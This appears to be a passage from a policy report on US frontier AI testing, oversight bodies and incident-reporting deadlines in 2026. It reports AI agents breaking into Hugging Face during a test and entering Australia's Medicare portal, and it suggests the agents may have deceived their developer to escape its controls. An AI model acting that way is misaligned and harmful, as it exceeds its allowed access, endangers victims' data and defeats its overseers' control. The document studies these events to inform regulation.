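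The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers and could catch technical errors, but they work under Defense Department contracts and may be less willing to challenge the government. Publishing the partner criteria seems easier to justify, because a hospital or power company could see why it was rejected without learning anything about the benchmarks.

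### How the government has carried it out

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would meet the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House didn't publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

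The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished by 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a company has to reveal a review's results, or even that it took place. The clearest public evidence that the process was working came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". His comment doesn't show what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

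The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents. The government has a plausible reason to hide its test questions, but it is harder to see how attackers would benefit from knowing who carries out a review, or how a developer applies for one or disputes the result.

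The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico story, quotes a senior official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that the United States wanted time to protect its own systems. Anthropic had not given the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested Astra before its release.

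This kind of delay reduces the number of people who could leak a model, but it deprives the developer of an experienced tester. The request also may not be fully voluntary, since a company that refuses it risks annoying an administration that can restrict its exports.

The main US testing centre is in a weak position to make up for lost British tests. The centre, previously called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says the centre has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the centre had been asked to report informally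 to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

Companies have made other promises that don't require them to tell the government about incidents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September. The agreement calls for internal checks, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to receive the results. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. If an auditor finds a dangerous weakness, the finding goes to the company's board.

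Some members of Congress want to require more of developers. A bill introduced in August would attach legal requirements to the testing agreements between the government and AI companies. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to require NSA reviews before a covered model's release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model might be released because an understaffed reviewer ran out of time.

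### Two incidents against the clock

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report. OpenAI, the testing organisation METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August.

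The victim warned the public within three days, while a full explanation took 44 days. Both timings made sense for their audiences, because other companies needed an early warning that they might be targets and investigators needed time to establish what the agents had done. But a government deciding whether similar tests should continue couldn't reasonably wait until the end of August.

If each law had applied and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July had started the clock, the first report would have been due on these dates:

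| Rule | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |

New York's law wasn't yet in force, and California's may not have covered the intrusion, because the public timeline doesn't show deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The agents might have deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but California's law counts such deception only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better.

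The second case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It happened in June but became known only in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, and it came up at a hearing in October.

The government learned of the discovery between 10 and 40 days after it was made, depending on when in August that was. Even a 10-day delay is longer than New York's 72-hour deadline or the EU code's five-day one. The disclosure would have met a 15-day deadline only if the discovery came on or after 26 August.

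These deadlines are useful only for comparison, because none of the AI laws compared here would have guaranteed Australia a report. California's reports go to a Californian office, which can share them with other American authorities. A foreign government whose website an AI agent enters still depends on the developer, or on some other law, for a warning. When the website is a health portal, that warning matters more than a report to the developer's home state, because Australian officials are the ones who can check whether anyone saw patients' records.

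A reporting deadline also can't help until someone notices the event, which took at least a month and possibly three in the Medicare case. Better monitoring could have saved more time there than a shorter legal deadline. NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency have since issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

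### How much detail a regulator needs

A regulator can do a lot with a conceptual account of an incident, even without the prompts or code that produced it. If a developer reports that its agents left a test environment and entered another organisation's system on a certain date, officials can warn the victim and ask whether other developers run similar tests. They can also count such incidents and check later whether the developer has fixed the cause.

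The victim needs more detail about what happened on its own system. Australian officials would need to know when the agent connected, which accounts it used and what it reached, so they could search their records and close any security gap. They wouldn't usually need to know how the developer had instructed the agent.

Regulators need operational detail when they have to judge a disputed claim for themselves. A summary couldn't settle the Fable 5 dispute, for example, because someone had to run the attack and variations of it. Regulators also need this detail to check a developer's claim to have repaired a weakness, or to find out whether the weakness affects other companies. Direct access to the model, as section 3 allows, also lets testers look for problems that the developer missed.

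Regulators could examine sensitive files without keeping copies by running tests on the developer's computers or in a secure research environment, then recording only the result and the evidence they relied on. The developer could keep the files for a fixed period, much as SB 53 requires for redacted documents, so that a court or another expert could check them. A cryptographic hash lodged with the regulator would reveal any later change to the files, though the developer could still lose them.

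The Cyber Resilience Act's staged reporting would also work for many AI incidents. A developer could send a short warning within a day, add general information within three days, and provide operational detail only when officials explain why they need it. This would warn officials early without filling a government database with working attacks, provided the agency has people who know which details to ask for.
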